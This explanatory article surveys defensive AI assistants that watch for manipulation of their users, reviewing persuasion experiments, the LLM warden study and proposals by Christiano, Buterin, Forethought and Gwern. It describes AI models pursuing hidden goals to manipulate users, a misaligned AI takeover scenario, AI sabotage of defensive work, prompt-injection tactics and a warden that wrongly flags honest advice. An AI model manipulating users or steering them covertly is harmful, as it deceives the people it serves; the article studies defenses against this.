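# Defensive AI assistants that counter persuasion on a user's behalf

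## What a defensive assistant is and how it is judged

A defensive assistant is an AI that monitors attempts to influence its user and responds on the user's behalf. These attempts can come from people or other AI systems. The assistant may point out manipulation, supply counterarguments or block the material. Interest has grown because conversational AI has become good at persuading people and because many people now ask it for advice on money, health and politics. Some defensive assistants are products, others are research prototypes, and many have only been proposed.

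Suppose a user with £5,000 in savings asks a chatbot which of two funds to buy. Fund A holds shares in the world's largest companies and charges 0.2% a year, about £10. Fund B charges 1.5%, about £75, and its manager pays the chatbot's operator for every new customer. The user doesn't know about the payment. The chatbot recommends Fund B, correctly cites last year's return of 11%, mentions the managers' long experience with young technology companies, and leaves out the fee. A second AI, which the user has installed for protection, reads every message. It has to decide whether the recommendation is a sales pitch or an honest opinion, and then whether to interrupt. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had volunteers take part in a conversation much like this one.

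In this example, the chatbot is the persuader and the second AI is the defender. The persuader's hidden goal, an outcome it pursues without telling the user, is to sell Fund B.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the definitions that later experiments use. It defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could at least in theory resist, which excludes threats and force. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

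The chatbot does wrong by concealing the payment and leaving out the fee. Everything it says is true, and a salesman who openly represented Fund B could say the same things without wronging anyone. Inventing the 11% would have been deception, and dwelling on how foolish the user will feel when friends get rich would have been manipulation even without a false statement, but the chatbot does neither.

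Philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be covert. Many accounts say it must, but El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples, and their own formal definition of manipulative AI output does not list covertness. For a defensive assistant, it makes sense to include concealment in the definition. Manipulation is then influence that works by misrepresenting facts, hiding aims or exploiting weaknesses in judgment, while persuasion works by giving the user reasons they can weigh.

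The line between fair and unfair influence is still blurred. Emotions and rules of thumb are often part of good reasoning. Fear of losing one's savings, for example, is a decent reason to avoid a volatile fund. A defender that flagged every appeal to fear would flag a doctor's warning about smoking. Fair and unfair influence also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

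They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their judgment, even if a purchase it leads to turns out well. Rational persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing the child is allergic to something in it. An assistant designed to stop manipulative methods will therefore behave differently from one designed to prevent harmful outcomes.

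### The three jobs of a defender

A defender has to take in some part of the exchange, decide whether anything is wrong with it, and respond.

A defensive assistant can only work with the information it has. In the fund example, the defender sees the chat but not the payment or the operator's instructions to the chatbot. It may also hold a user model, meaning stored information and inferences about the user. A recommendation for a risky fund looks much stranger if the defender knows that the user needs the money next spring. But keeping a user model also means that one more company holds the user's financial details.

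A defender can judge whether something is wrong by looking for manipulative wording, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, or by checking facts. It can also answer the user's question independently and compare the two recommendations, or track which option the persuader keeps returning to. In the fund conversation, checking the wording and the facts would reveal very little, while an independent comparison would reveal the fee immediately.

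A defensive assistant can stay silent, flag a message, explain, argue back, block the message, or act in the user's place. Mistakes become more serious as the assistant intervenes more. Wrongly flagging a message wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while wrongly blocking one may mean the user never hears about a good investment fund.

Existing and proposed systems differ on all of this. The warden of Wachowiak and colleagues can read the visible chat and may advise the user privately or stay silent, but it cannot block anything. DISARM, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), flags and explains tactics inside the chat. Tactic classifiers only identify tactics and leave the response to others. Warning labels flag individual posts, debunking chatbots argue back, and teaching tools try to improve the user's own judgment so that the user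 still decides. Phone-scam detectors need access to calls, which is a lot of access to give. Commercial personal agents may read email and spend money, which gives them more access and power than any of the others, and the companies behind them have their own interests. Proposed personal AIs that screen all incoming influence would filter the most. In every case, judgment may fail if the defender and persuader derive from the same model and share its blind spots.

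### Evidence that there is something to defend against

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated them again. One group talked to a neutral agent. A second group talked to an agent with a hidden goal, whose prompt awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one of the harmful options, chosen in advance, and none for the good one. A third group talked to an agent with the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

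In the purchase scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-goal agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had the strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful.

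Google DeepMind ran a far larger test with a task close to the fund example. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro. The finance participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. The model then argued for one of the two, while a control group read information cards slanted the same way. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, about 65% switched when the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, compared with about 62% when it was given only a covert goal and instructed not to deceive, and about 35% after reading the cards. The effect was weaker on public policy. In the health task, a model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. Because the cards were also slanted, these comparisons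 measure what conversation adds to one-sided information rather than the full difference from neutral advice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a catalog in which one title in five was secretly sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored titles higher, participants picked one 22.4% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, the rate was 61.2%. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, the rate fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those participants reported noticing any bias. Hiding its intent evidently made the chatbot less persuasive, so a defender that catches only overt persuasion might still help by pushing persuaders toward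 subtler, less effective methods.

AI persuasion can change people's beliefs as well as their purchases. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o an everyday question. Before and after, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a benign one or none. A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief.

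The largest body of evidence is political. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, and a system tuned for maximum persuasion moved it by an estimated 15.9 points. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Personal information about the user added less than a point. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims it made, which explained an estimated 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions. The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the maximum-persuasion conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and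 nearly 30% were inaccurate.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that a fact-checker is the right defense. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose but it did not become more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason people change their minds. A defender could therefore correct every one of them and leave much of the influence in place. Most of what remained would be true and relevant facts, which rational persuasion is supposed to use, even if someone had chosen them all to support one side.

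Newer models have become more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, but it still matched debaters who had trained against it for about eight hours.

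Much of the evidence from these studies goes against relying on manipulative wording to identify manipulation. The agents in Sabour and colleagues did as well without a list of strategies as with one. In the public-policy conversations of Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the prompt asked for them and 8.8% when it did not, yet there was no detectable difference in how often the two versions changed minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. When Shen and colleagues ran existing manipulation detectors over their conversations, the results had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Those detectors were not designed to predict belief change, and a clumsy attempt at manipulation may deserve a flag even if it fails. But a defender that looks only for manipulative tactics will probably miss a polite, well-informed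 persuader with a bad goal.

### The measures

Five quantities describe how well a defender does.

The persuader's success rate is the share of conversations that end with the user choosing what the persuader secretly wanted. It should be compared with a baseline, because some users would have chosen that option anyway. In the e-book study, 20% would have done so by chance alone. The success rate also doesn't measure harm to users. The sponsored e-books in that study were a random fifth of the catalog, so on average they were no worse than the rest, and readers kept them rather than take a dollar in cash about as often as readers in the other groups kept theirs.

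Belief shift is the user's rating of a statement after the conversation minus the rating before, so its sign shows the direction of the change. Shen and colleagues report an average movement of 15.7 points, but that figure ignores direction and includes the conversations without a hidden goal. Their standardized effect of 0.148 suggests a net movement of only about 3 points, if they computed it from the spread of the shifts. Most studies take the second rating minutes after the chat, when the effect is largest.

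A miss is manipulative content that gets no flag, and a false alarm is a flag on honest content. A designer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a detector on conversations between AI assistants and simulated users. When the detector gave a yes-or-no verdict, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set a low threshold, it missed only 20%, but a low threshold also makes false alarms more likely.

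How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that really are manipulative. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 20 conversations in 1,000 are manipulative, and a defender misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It raises 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. This problem tends not to show up in experiments, because researchers make half or more of their persuaders dishonest.

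Loss of good advice is the drop in the share of users who follow an honest recommendation when a defender is present. It differs from the false-alarm rate because users can ignore a false alarm, and because a defender's presence alone might make some users wary. Wachowiak and colleagues found that their warden cut the persuader's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but also lowered the share of users who followed honest agents' recommendations by 8.6 points.

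A one-line program could answer every message with a warning not to trust the chatbot. If users obey, the persuader's success rate falls to its baseline, belief shift drops to about zero, and no manipulative message goes unflagged. By those measures, this defender beats every serious system. But its false-alarm rate is 100%, its flags carry no information, and its users lose everything an honest adviser could have told them. In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, the neutral agent moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, and blanket distrust would have eliminated that benefit. Outside a short experiment, people would also stop reading the warnings and lose the protection.

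An experiment can detect a defender that only makes users more suspicious in general if some of the persuaders are honest, and not otherwise. In Smith and colleagues' study, all 488 participants faced an agent with a harmful goal, so we cannot tell from the 78% reduction in belief shift alone whether the defender improved their judgment or made them suspicious in general. Political topics are harder to test. Anyone can check that Fund A is cheaper than Fund B, but no researcher can supply the correct final opinion on immigration, and without one there is no agreed way to count how much good advice a defender led users to reject.

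## Proposals for a personal AI that screens influence

Most proposals for defensive assistants describe an AI that screens everything other people and machines send to a user, not one that only shows a warning beside a chat window. The designs differ mainly in what the AI examines and in why the user should trust it.

### Judging a message by its likely effect

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a story in which AI systems gradually take control of the world from humans while every indicator that people watch keeps improving. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why AI-written propaganda hadn't driven everyone in the story mad first. Christiano replied that the AIs were still good enough to protect people, most of whom would never come across hostile content. Dai asked how people could avoid such content without cutting themselves off from everyone outside a bubble of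 trusted AIs and humans.

Christiano proposed several layers of defense. People would ignore unsolicited messages from strangers. Automated systems would read the rest and tell the recipient what effect the sender seems to intend. Senders would put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and pay if the recipient would, on reflection, judge the message harmful. The deposit makes even a mediocre detector useful. If a sender stakes £100 and the recipient's AI recognizes one manipulative message in five, perhaps weeks later, each attempt costs the manipulator £20 on average. But a detector that wrongly flags one honest message in ten would cost honest senders an average of £10 a message, and many of them would stop writing.

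A manipulator chooses a message by predicting that it will probably lead the recipient to do something for a reason the recipient wouldn't endorse. Christiano argued that an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. The detector depends on this claim, which implies that recognizing a manipulative message should take about as much skill as composing one.

In Dai's counterexample, an attacker has an AI talk to Christiano in Dai's name for years. The AI sounds like a friend who enjoys discussing ethics, but its aim is to convert him gradually to some ideology without ever triggering a flag. A filter might catch this by predicting what the real Dai would say and flagging departures. But then, whenever Dai honestly changed his mind, his own AI might warn him that saying so would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral ideas would develop in whatever direction the filters predicted.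 People might also be unable to repair the filters together, since any proposed repair could be an attack.

Christiano had a different filter in mind, one that looks at what a message does and not at whether its author seems to be in character. He sketched a simple model of it. Let X be the judgment a user would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgment they actually reach after reading a message M, and X″ the defender's best estimate of X once it has seen M and X′. If A is everything the attacker knows, and the defender knows all of that too, then

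E[X″ | A, M] = E[X | A].

The attacker can shift the user's rating (X′) but cannot expect to shift the defender's estimate of the user's considered view (X″) in a chosen direction, because the defender anticipates the shift and corrects for it. Suppose a sales message reliably raises people's rating of Fund B by 40 points. A defender that knows this and sees a user's rating climb from 20 to 60 will conclude that the user's considered view is still about 20.

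This result depends on strong assumptions, and Christiano listed several of the problems himself. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. The attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. An attacker could draft several natural-sounding messages and send only the most persuasive one. The defender never sees the rejected drafts, so it would need a run of such messages to notice that they all lean the same way. If the right answer depends on facts that only other people know, the defender may be unable to tell a slanted selection of facts from good evidence.

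That last case closely resembles the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable, mostly accurate claims. Even a perfect forecast of the resulting belief shift would not establish whether the user ought to resist it. But personal information made so little difference in those experiments that a defender might forecast a message's effect fairly well without much data about its user.

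Christiano suspected that the problem was manageable in principle but might still be too hard for civilization in practice. He suggested that people postpone debate on the hardest questions, those about what is right, and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about values. For values, at least, this is close to the bubble Dai had asked about.

### An analyzer slightly weaker than the persuader

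Christiano's argument assumes a defender as capable as the attacker. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would accept a slightly less capable one. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI persuades governments to trust it and kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses barely change.

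His essay covers bioweapons and hacking as well as persuasion. He warns that an AI could convince enough people that they need no defenses and that anyone who builds them is a criminal. He proposes a more fragmented media landscape and, for each person, an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then have to convince a person assisted by an analyzer that is only "slightly less" superintelligent. He cites a modest forerunner, the Taiwanese app Message Checker, which scans on the phone itself for suspect links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Because he doubts that everyone would adopt such tools quickly, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs before making a decision.

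Vitalik Buterin's proposal requires an analyzer that is nearly as capable as the persuader, loyal to the user, and able to run on hardware the user controls. Analyzing an argument also has to be somewhat easier than inventing it, or the weaker AI won't be able to counter the stronger one. Buterin doesn't estimate how much weaker the analyzer can be and still work.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, disputes the assumption that a defensive AI would be loyal to its user. In the scenario's ending where everyone dies, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading company's one serious rival has raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust an analyzer from that rival anyway. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski added that even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train on similar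 data with similar methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked people who expect defense to keep up why nobody had already built an AI that could talk users out of the delusions some chatbots had drawn them into.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that developers who feared for their lives could ask their AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology and have human experts write a separate list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the developers could train against it. Kokotajlo answered that a hostile AI could fund plenty of worthy projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, because people would never agree that those gaps were strong evidence of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden thought that pressure from a whole company would have a real effect on its AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had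 been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and where only a few junior employees fear it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the leading AI a defender could safely be. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. His argument applies less to persuasion, which doesn't require building physical infrastructure.

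Kokotajlo's objection seems strong against personal analyzers as a defense against an AI takeover, but it has little bearing on the chatbot that sells Fund B. The persuaders in the experiments described so far were mostly ordinary commercial models following a prompt, and a user can already run an equally capable model against them. In such cases, the open questions are whether the defending model will detect what the persuader is doing, and who controls the defending model.

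### Watching the decision instead of the message

Every design so far tries to recognize bad influence as it arrives. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead describes a "guardian angel" that checks what the user is about to do. The software runs on top of the user's mail, chat, documents and phone, and warns them before they do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to their stated values.

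The system works in three stages. First it gathers context, such as recent messages and keystrokes, the recipient's identity, the user's existing promises and how full their calendar is, and keeps this on the device where possible. Classifiers then check for common mistakes, including legal, financial and interpersonal ones, and for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset. Finally the system chooses how strongly to intervene. It can do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis or, if the user has opted in, alert a trusted third party. It also offers alternatives, such as a rewritten email or a delay. The aim is for the user to endorse the decision later, whatever they feel at the moment.

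In the fund example, this assistant could ignore the sales conversation. It would act when the user tried to move £5,000 into Fund B, and could then point out that a similar fund costs £65 a year less. Even if the persuader hid its purpose well, the assistant would still see the purchase. This is an advantage because existing detectors were bad at predicting changes in belief.

The approach has two drawbacks. It does nothing for beliefs that never lead to a distinct action, which include many political beliefs. The assistant also has to judge the decision itself, including many foolish decisions that nobody manipulated the user into making, and someone who wants protection from salesmen may not want comments on their spending.

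Later endorsement is also an unreliable target. Discussing recommendation feeds, Forethought concedes that people may struggle to say which content was good for them, and that a good system may need preference data that only a good system could collect. Manipulation makes this worse, because a successful persuader also changes what its victim endorses. Most participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found the manipulative agents helpful, so a defender trained on ratings like those would learn not to counter such agents.

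Forethought considers no part of the design obviously out of reach, but expects building it to be a major software project. Gathering context smoothly is difficult, running the models may be expensive, and the warnings have to be reliable enough that users don't find them annoying. People might not keep a mediocre version switched on, so Forethought suggests building components now and waiting for models to improve. It proposes starting with narrow products, such as a plugin that catches angry emails or a check on expensive trades at financial firms. To avoid seeming paternalistic, it would present the product as a way to catch silly mistakes.

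It also warns of "fallen angels", closely related systems that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A classifier that recognizes when a user is too tired to decide well, for example, would also help a dishonest seller time an offer. A user who sees only occasional prompts would have trouble telling whether the installed system was protective or manipulative. Whether a company would be tempted to build the manipulative kind depends on how it makes money.

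### A model trained to be its user

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, wants to remove the conflict of interest altogether by making the assistant a copy of its user. The proposal shares its name with Forethought's but has a very different design: a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. Its main aim is to make the user a hundred times more productive, and protection comes second. The copy would screen every message for sophisticated attacks, such as networks of fake sources that back each other up.

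Gwern traces his worry to calling his great-aunt and repeatedly reaching a full voicemail box. Her daughter explained that this was deliberate. The great-aunt no longer trusted herself to deal with phone scams, so the daughter screened her calls. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years.

Training starts from a model with as little of the standard chatbot personality as possible. The model learns to predict the user's emails, chat logs and other writing. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model tends to memorize text without drawing connections, so this one also writes paraphrases, questions and commentary on the material and trains on those. Then it interviews the user. The system runs several versions of the model on each question or action and asks the user where they disagree. After that, the weights keep changing as new text arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation,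 with a little old data mixed in to preserve earlier skills. The user's corrections also go into the weights, whereas a normal chatbot may repeat a corrected mistake in the next session.

Gwern's optimism about corrections is based partly on the theory of imitation learning, particularly an algorithm called DAgger. A learner that only studies recordings of an expert can do badly after its first error, because the error takes it into situations the recordings never covered. If it errs with probability ε at each step, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as εT². With DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the resulting situations, and the learner retrains. Under suitable conditions, this reduces the growth to roughly εT. For 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the first bound allows 1,000 mistakes and the second about one.

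But these bounds measure departures from the expert, who in this case is the user. If a scam fools the user, the model learns the same mistake from the user's answer.

The design is expensive. Gwern estimates that updating the weights costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and an ensemble of three models costs more than six times as much as one frozen model. He tells designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, sold first to people such as chief executives and researchers. He also disagrees with Vitalik about hardware. He argues that most people don't want to maintain a server, so he expects the models to run on tamper-proof cloud machines, with encrypted connections and a way for users to verify what software is running. Such a machine would hold about as complete a record of a person's life as anyone has ever stored in one place.

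Gwern has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea. An earlier version of the essay, in which he rated his confidence as "possible", mentioned a company only as something that would exist. In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters that would learn from about a gigabyte of his own writing. The tests he plans concern essays and readers' questions, not screening out manipulation.

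### Whether one user makes a model harder to hijack

An assistant that reads hostile messages is itself a target. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read, hoping it will follow them. Gwern argues that such attacks succeed because a chatbot serves everybody. Almost any instruction would be legitimate for some user, so the model has little basis for refusing one. A model that serves one person can check whether an instruction fits that person. If its user has no contacts in Russia, a request to send passwords to a Russian address makes no sense, and the model can treat it as strange text rather than as an order.

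Gwern's proposal probably does help against crude attacks, but he presents it as speculation, and attackers would adapt. A model that keeps refining its picture of one person will look for more information about that person, so an attacker could disguise a hostile message as an old diary entry or as advice on how to interpret the user's preferences. If the message changed the model's idea of what its user wants, the attacker would not need the model to follow a stranger's instructions.

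Continual training could make a personal model either less or more vulnerable to attack. Attackers can reuse a successful attack on a frozen model until its developer retrains it, while a correction could fix the vulnerability in a personal model within the day. But if hostile text enters the training data unnoticed, its influence may last, because every later judgment would come from the altered weights. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

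### Whether a copy shares its user's weaknesses

The great-aunt's arrangement works because her daughter is a different person. A faithful copy of the great-aunt would believe the caller too. A model that has learned to respond as its user does may be persuaded by whatever persuades the user, including flattery and appeals to their politics. It might even be persuaded more easily, since it reads in full the messages a bored user would skip.

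Gwern answers that the copy should share the user's values but not their limits. It produces what the user would produce, "but with higher quality", because it thinks for longer, remembers more and receives periodic upgrades to its underlying model. When it is unsure, it asks the user. This is coherent in principle, since two people can want the same things from a pension even if only one of them notices the fee.

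The training data doesn't label which of a user's choices reflect their values and which are mistakes. Someone who repeatedly buys from pushy salesmen may enjoy the products or may be unable to say no, and a model can predict the next purchase without determining which. Gwern suggests judging a copy of the user by measures that include its prediction accuracy, how often the user approves of its output and how much they edit its drafts. A copy that reproduces the user's gullibility could do well on all of these. The draft *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* proposes a similar test for people who haven't written much, in which a model sees ten tweets from a held-out browsing session and tries to predict the user's reactions. A defender with a perfect score on this test would reproduce the user's reactions even to tweets that had fooled them.

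An AI copy of the user might work better as a test subject than as a judge. Christiano's defender has to predict how a message will change its user's mind, and a good copy could supply that prediction. The system would show the copy the message, measure how far its opinion moved, and pass the result to a different model not built to resemble the user. Nobody seems to have tried this. An attacker who stole the copy would also have a very good tool for testing messages before sending them.

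Asking the user works only while the user's judgment is still sound. Suppose someone loses their faith over six months of conversation with a new friend. The assistant has to treat this as either growth or the result of an attack, and if it asks the user, the answer in July will be the opposite of the answer in January. Gwern's principles don't settle the matter, because they forbid the assistant to steer its user in any way that doesn't derive from the user, but also require it to help the user develop. Dai had found the same problem in 2021, in filters that mistake a sincere change of mind for a compromised one.

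### Choosing who filters

If an AI reads everything first, the user has to decide whether to believe the AI instead of whether to believe each message. This can be worthwhile, because one careful decision about a filter could replace thousands of hurried ones about messages. But a mistake about the filter affects everything that passes through it, and the user gets little feedback because they never see what it blocked.

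The proposals differ in why users should trust the assistant. Vitalik relies on local hardware and on no single AI being far ahead of the rest. Forethought wants users to see where information comes from, how the system secures their data and how well it has performed. Its assistant advises far more than it blocks. Gwern's assistant is a copy of the user, who can trust it as much as they trust themselves. When they use it in private, they should be free of pressure from anyone else's goals, including the developer's. He adds that such models would be only one layer in a society-wide defense and would not solve AI alignment in general.

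Identity is the most appealing of these answers and the hardest to verify. The software check Gwern describes can prove which program is running on a remote server, but not that the program judges as its user would. He also recommends that the founders of such a company keep voting control, so users would still depend on the founders' intentions.

His design keeps a permanent log of all relevant interactions, which could help. A user could read a random sample of blocked messages every week and look for ones the assistant should have let through. This would work well for job offers and emails from friends. It would work less well for skilled persuasion, since a user who would have believed a message in the inbox might also believe it in the log.

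## The LLM warden, a second model that advises the user in private

Most of the personal AIs in these proposals have not been built. Wachowiak and colleagues have built a much simpler defender, the warden, and tested it with people. It is an ordinary large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, with a prompt of about a page that tells it to watch one conversation and advise one side. The warden cannot block anything, so a user who gets bad advice can still check it against the original message.

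### What the warden sees and sends

In each round of conversation, the persuader first writes to the user. The warden then reads the visible conversation and either sends the user a private note or stays silent. Then the user answers. After the last round, the user must make a choice. The persuader never sees the notes, and the warden never sees the persuader's instructions or the private reasoning that many models write before they reply.

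Under its prompt, the warden should step in when the conversation shows clear manipulation tactics (such as false urgency or guilt), suspicious claims, growing pressure after the user resists, attempts to get around normal procedures, or signs that the user is giving way. It should stay silent about routine requests, anything the user is already handling well, and concerns that are only speculative. Each note starts with a risk rating of medium or high, followed by two or three sentences that include one concrete thing to do.

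Wachowiak and colleagues took the idea for the warden from AI control, a field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against the people who run them. A typical control monitor reads what a coding agent does and stops dangerous actions. This works less well for persuasion, where a single sentence is rarely dangerous and the user may have good reasons to agree with it, so the warden only advises the user.

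### Four decisions, with and without a warden

The 120 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each had four AI conversations, two with a dishonest persuader and two with an honest assistant, in random order. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none. The persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

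In the hiring task, participants chose between two job candidates with the help of an AI consultant, whose hidden goal was to get the weaker one hired. In the file task, a coding agent helping to set up a website tried to get access to the participant's entire home directory. In a third task, participants needed a business strategy to present to a board, and the persuader pushed a bold plan although the figures supported a safe one. In the investment task, a broker steered participants toward whichever of three funds paid it a high fee.

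The persuader's overall success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4% with a warden. The drop was 45 points for investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result was not statistically significant. Wachowiak and colleagues think the warden was worse at warning people in the hiring task, but the study is too small to rule out that it worked just as well there. If the groups were of equal size, each task had only about 30 hostile conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the margin of error on each task's drop is over 20 points either way. The pooled drop of 35 points is much more certain, with a margin of roughly 12 points.

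Some participants would probably have chosen badly even without manipulation, as some did with the neutral agent in the study by Sabour and colleagues. Warnings about manipulation may therefore have been unable to prevent many of the bad decisions that participants still made with a warden.

Some of the warden's notes flagged persuasion by comparing the request with the user's task. In one investment chat, the warden noted that the broker kept pushing a fund after the user had repeatedly given sound calculations in favor of another, and it advised the user to stick to the calculations. In a file-access chat, it noted that a website project doesn't require someone's whole home directory. Other notes mainly named tactics, such as guilt and peer pressure in the board pitch.

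Comparing the request with the task probably matters a good deal, because a persuader may give no cue that a warden could report. Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 8.8% of replies when the persuader had a covert goal alone. At that rate, ten replies have about a 40% chance of containing no cue, assuming that cues occur independently.

### The cost to honest advisers

The share of conversations with honest assistants that ended in the right decision fell by 8.6 points, for reasons that differed by task.

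In hiring, the warden tended to misclassify discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In one case, a user expressed a preference for a candidate, and an honest consultant immediately raised doubts about that candidate, as a consultant should. The warden reported this as an attempt to undermine the decision. In the investment task, some users already leaned toward avoiding the worst outcome, although their instructions were to maximize returns. The warden encouraged this preference and described an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation.

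The loss in the file task was milder. Users with a warden were less willing to open a folder to an honest coding agent, but they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file it needed. The study counts these narrower offers as failures, though many security experts would approve of them. In the board pitch, the warden moved people toward the better plan. The average therefore combines a benefit in one task with losses in the others, and it understates the damage in hiring and investment. It is also imprecise, because each group had about 120 honest conversations, and the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20 points.

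The gap between 35.0 and 8.6 doesn't quite show that the warden can tell honest advisers from dishonest ones, because making users suspicious of every adviser would also hurt dishonest persuaders more. Participants had the candidates' profiles, or the funds' odds and fees, in front of them. A suspicious user who goes back to those documents will reject a dishonest recommendation, and will often reach the same choice that an honest adviser would have suggested. A harder test would give the honest adviser relevant facts that the user lacks, or give a third group of users a warden that sends its notes at random. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say whether the warden's presence, its alerts or the content of its advice changed people's decisions.

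Participants liked the warden. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.9 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and predictable, and 3.8 for reliability and competence, although few had used anything similar. These ratings are weak evidence of how good its advice was, because participants filled in the survey before the researchers told them which assistants had been dishonest. Anyone the warden had talked out of a good decision had no way of knowing it at that point.

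### Personal profiles did not help the persuader

Each participant talked with one dishonest persuader that had a profile of them and one that did not. The profile contained scores for five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and answers to questions about the participant's experience with chatbots, programming and investing. With the profile, the persuader's success changed by −0.2 points in the file task, +3.7 in investment, −18.8 in hiring and +20.1 in the board pitch. None of these differences was significant, and with so few conversations per task, chance would produce swings of 20 points in both directions. The study could easily have missed a real effect of 5 or 10 points.

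Larger samples also suggest that a profile helps the persuader little. In simulations with LLMs as users, the persuader succeeded an estimated 27.7% of the time without a profile and 29.7% with one. With a warden present, the estimates were 4.4% without a profile and 4.2% with one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, the gain from personalization stayed below one point even when models were trained on personal data.

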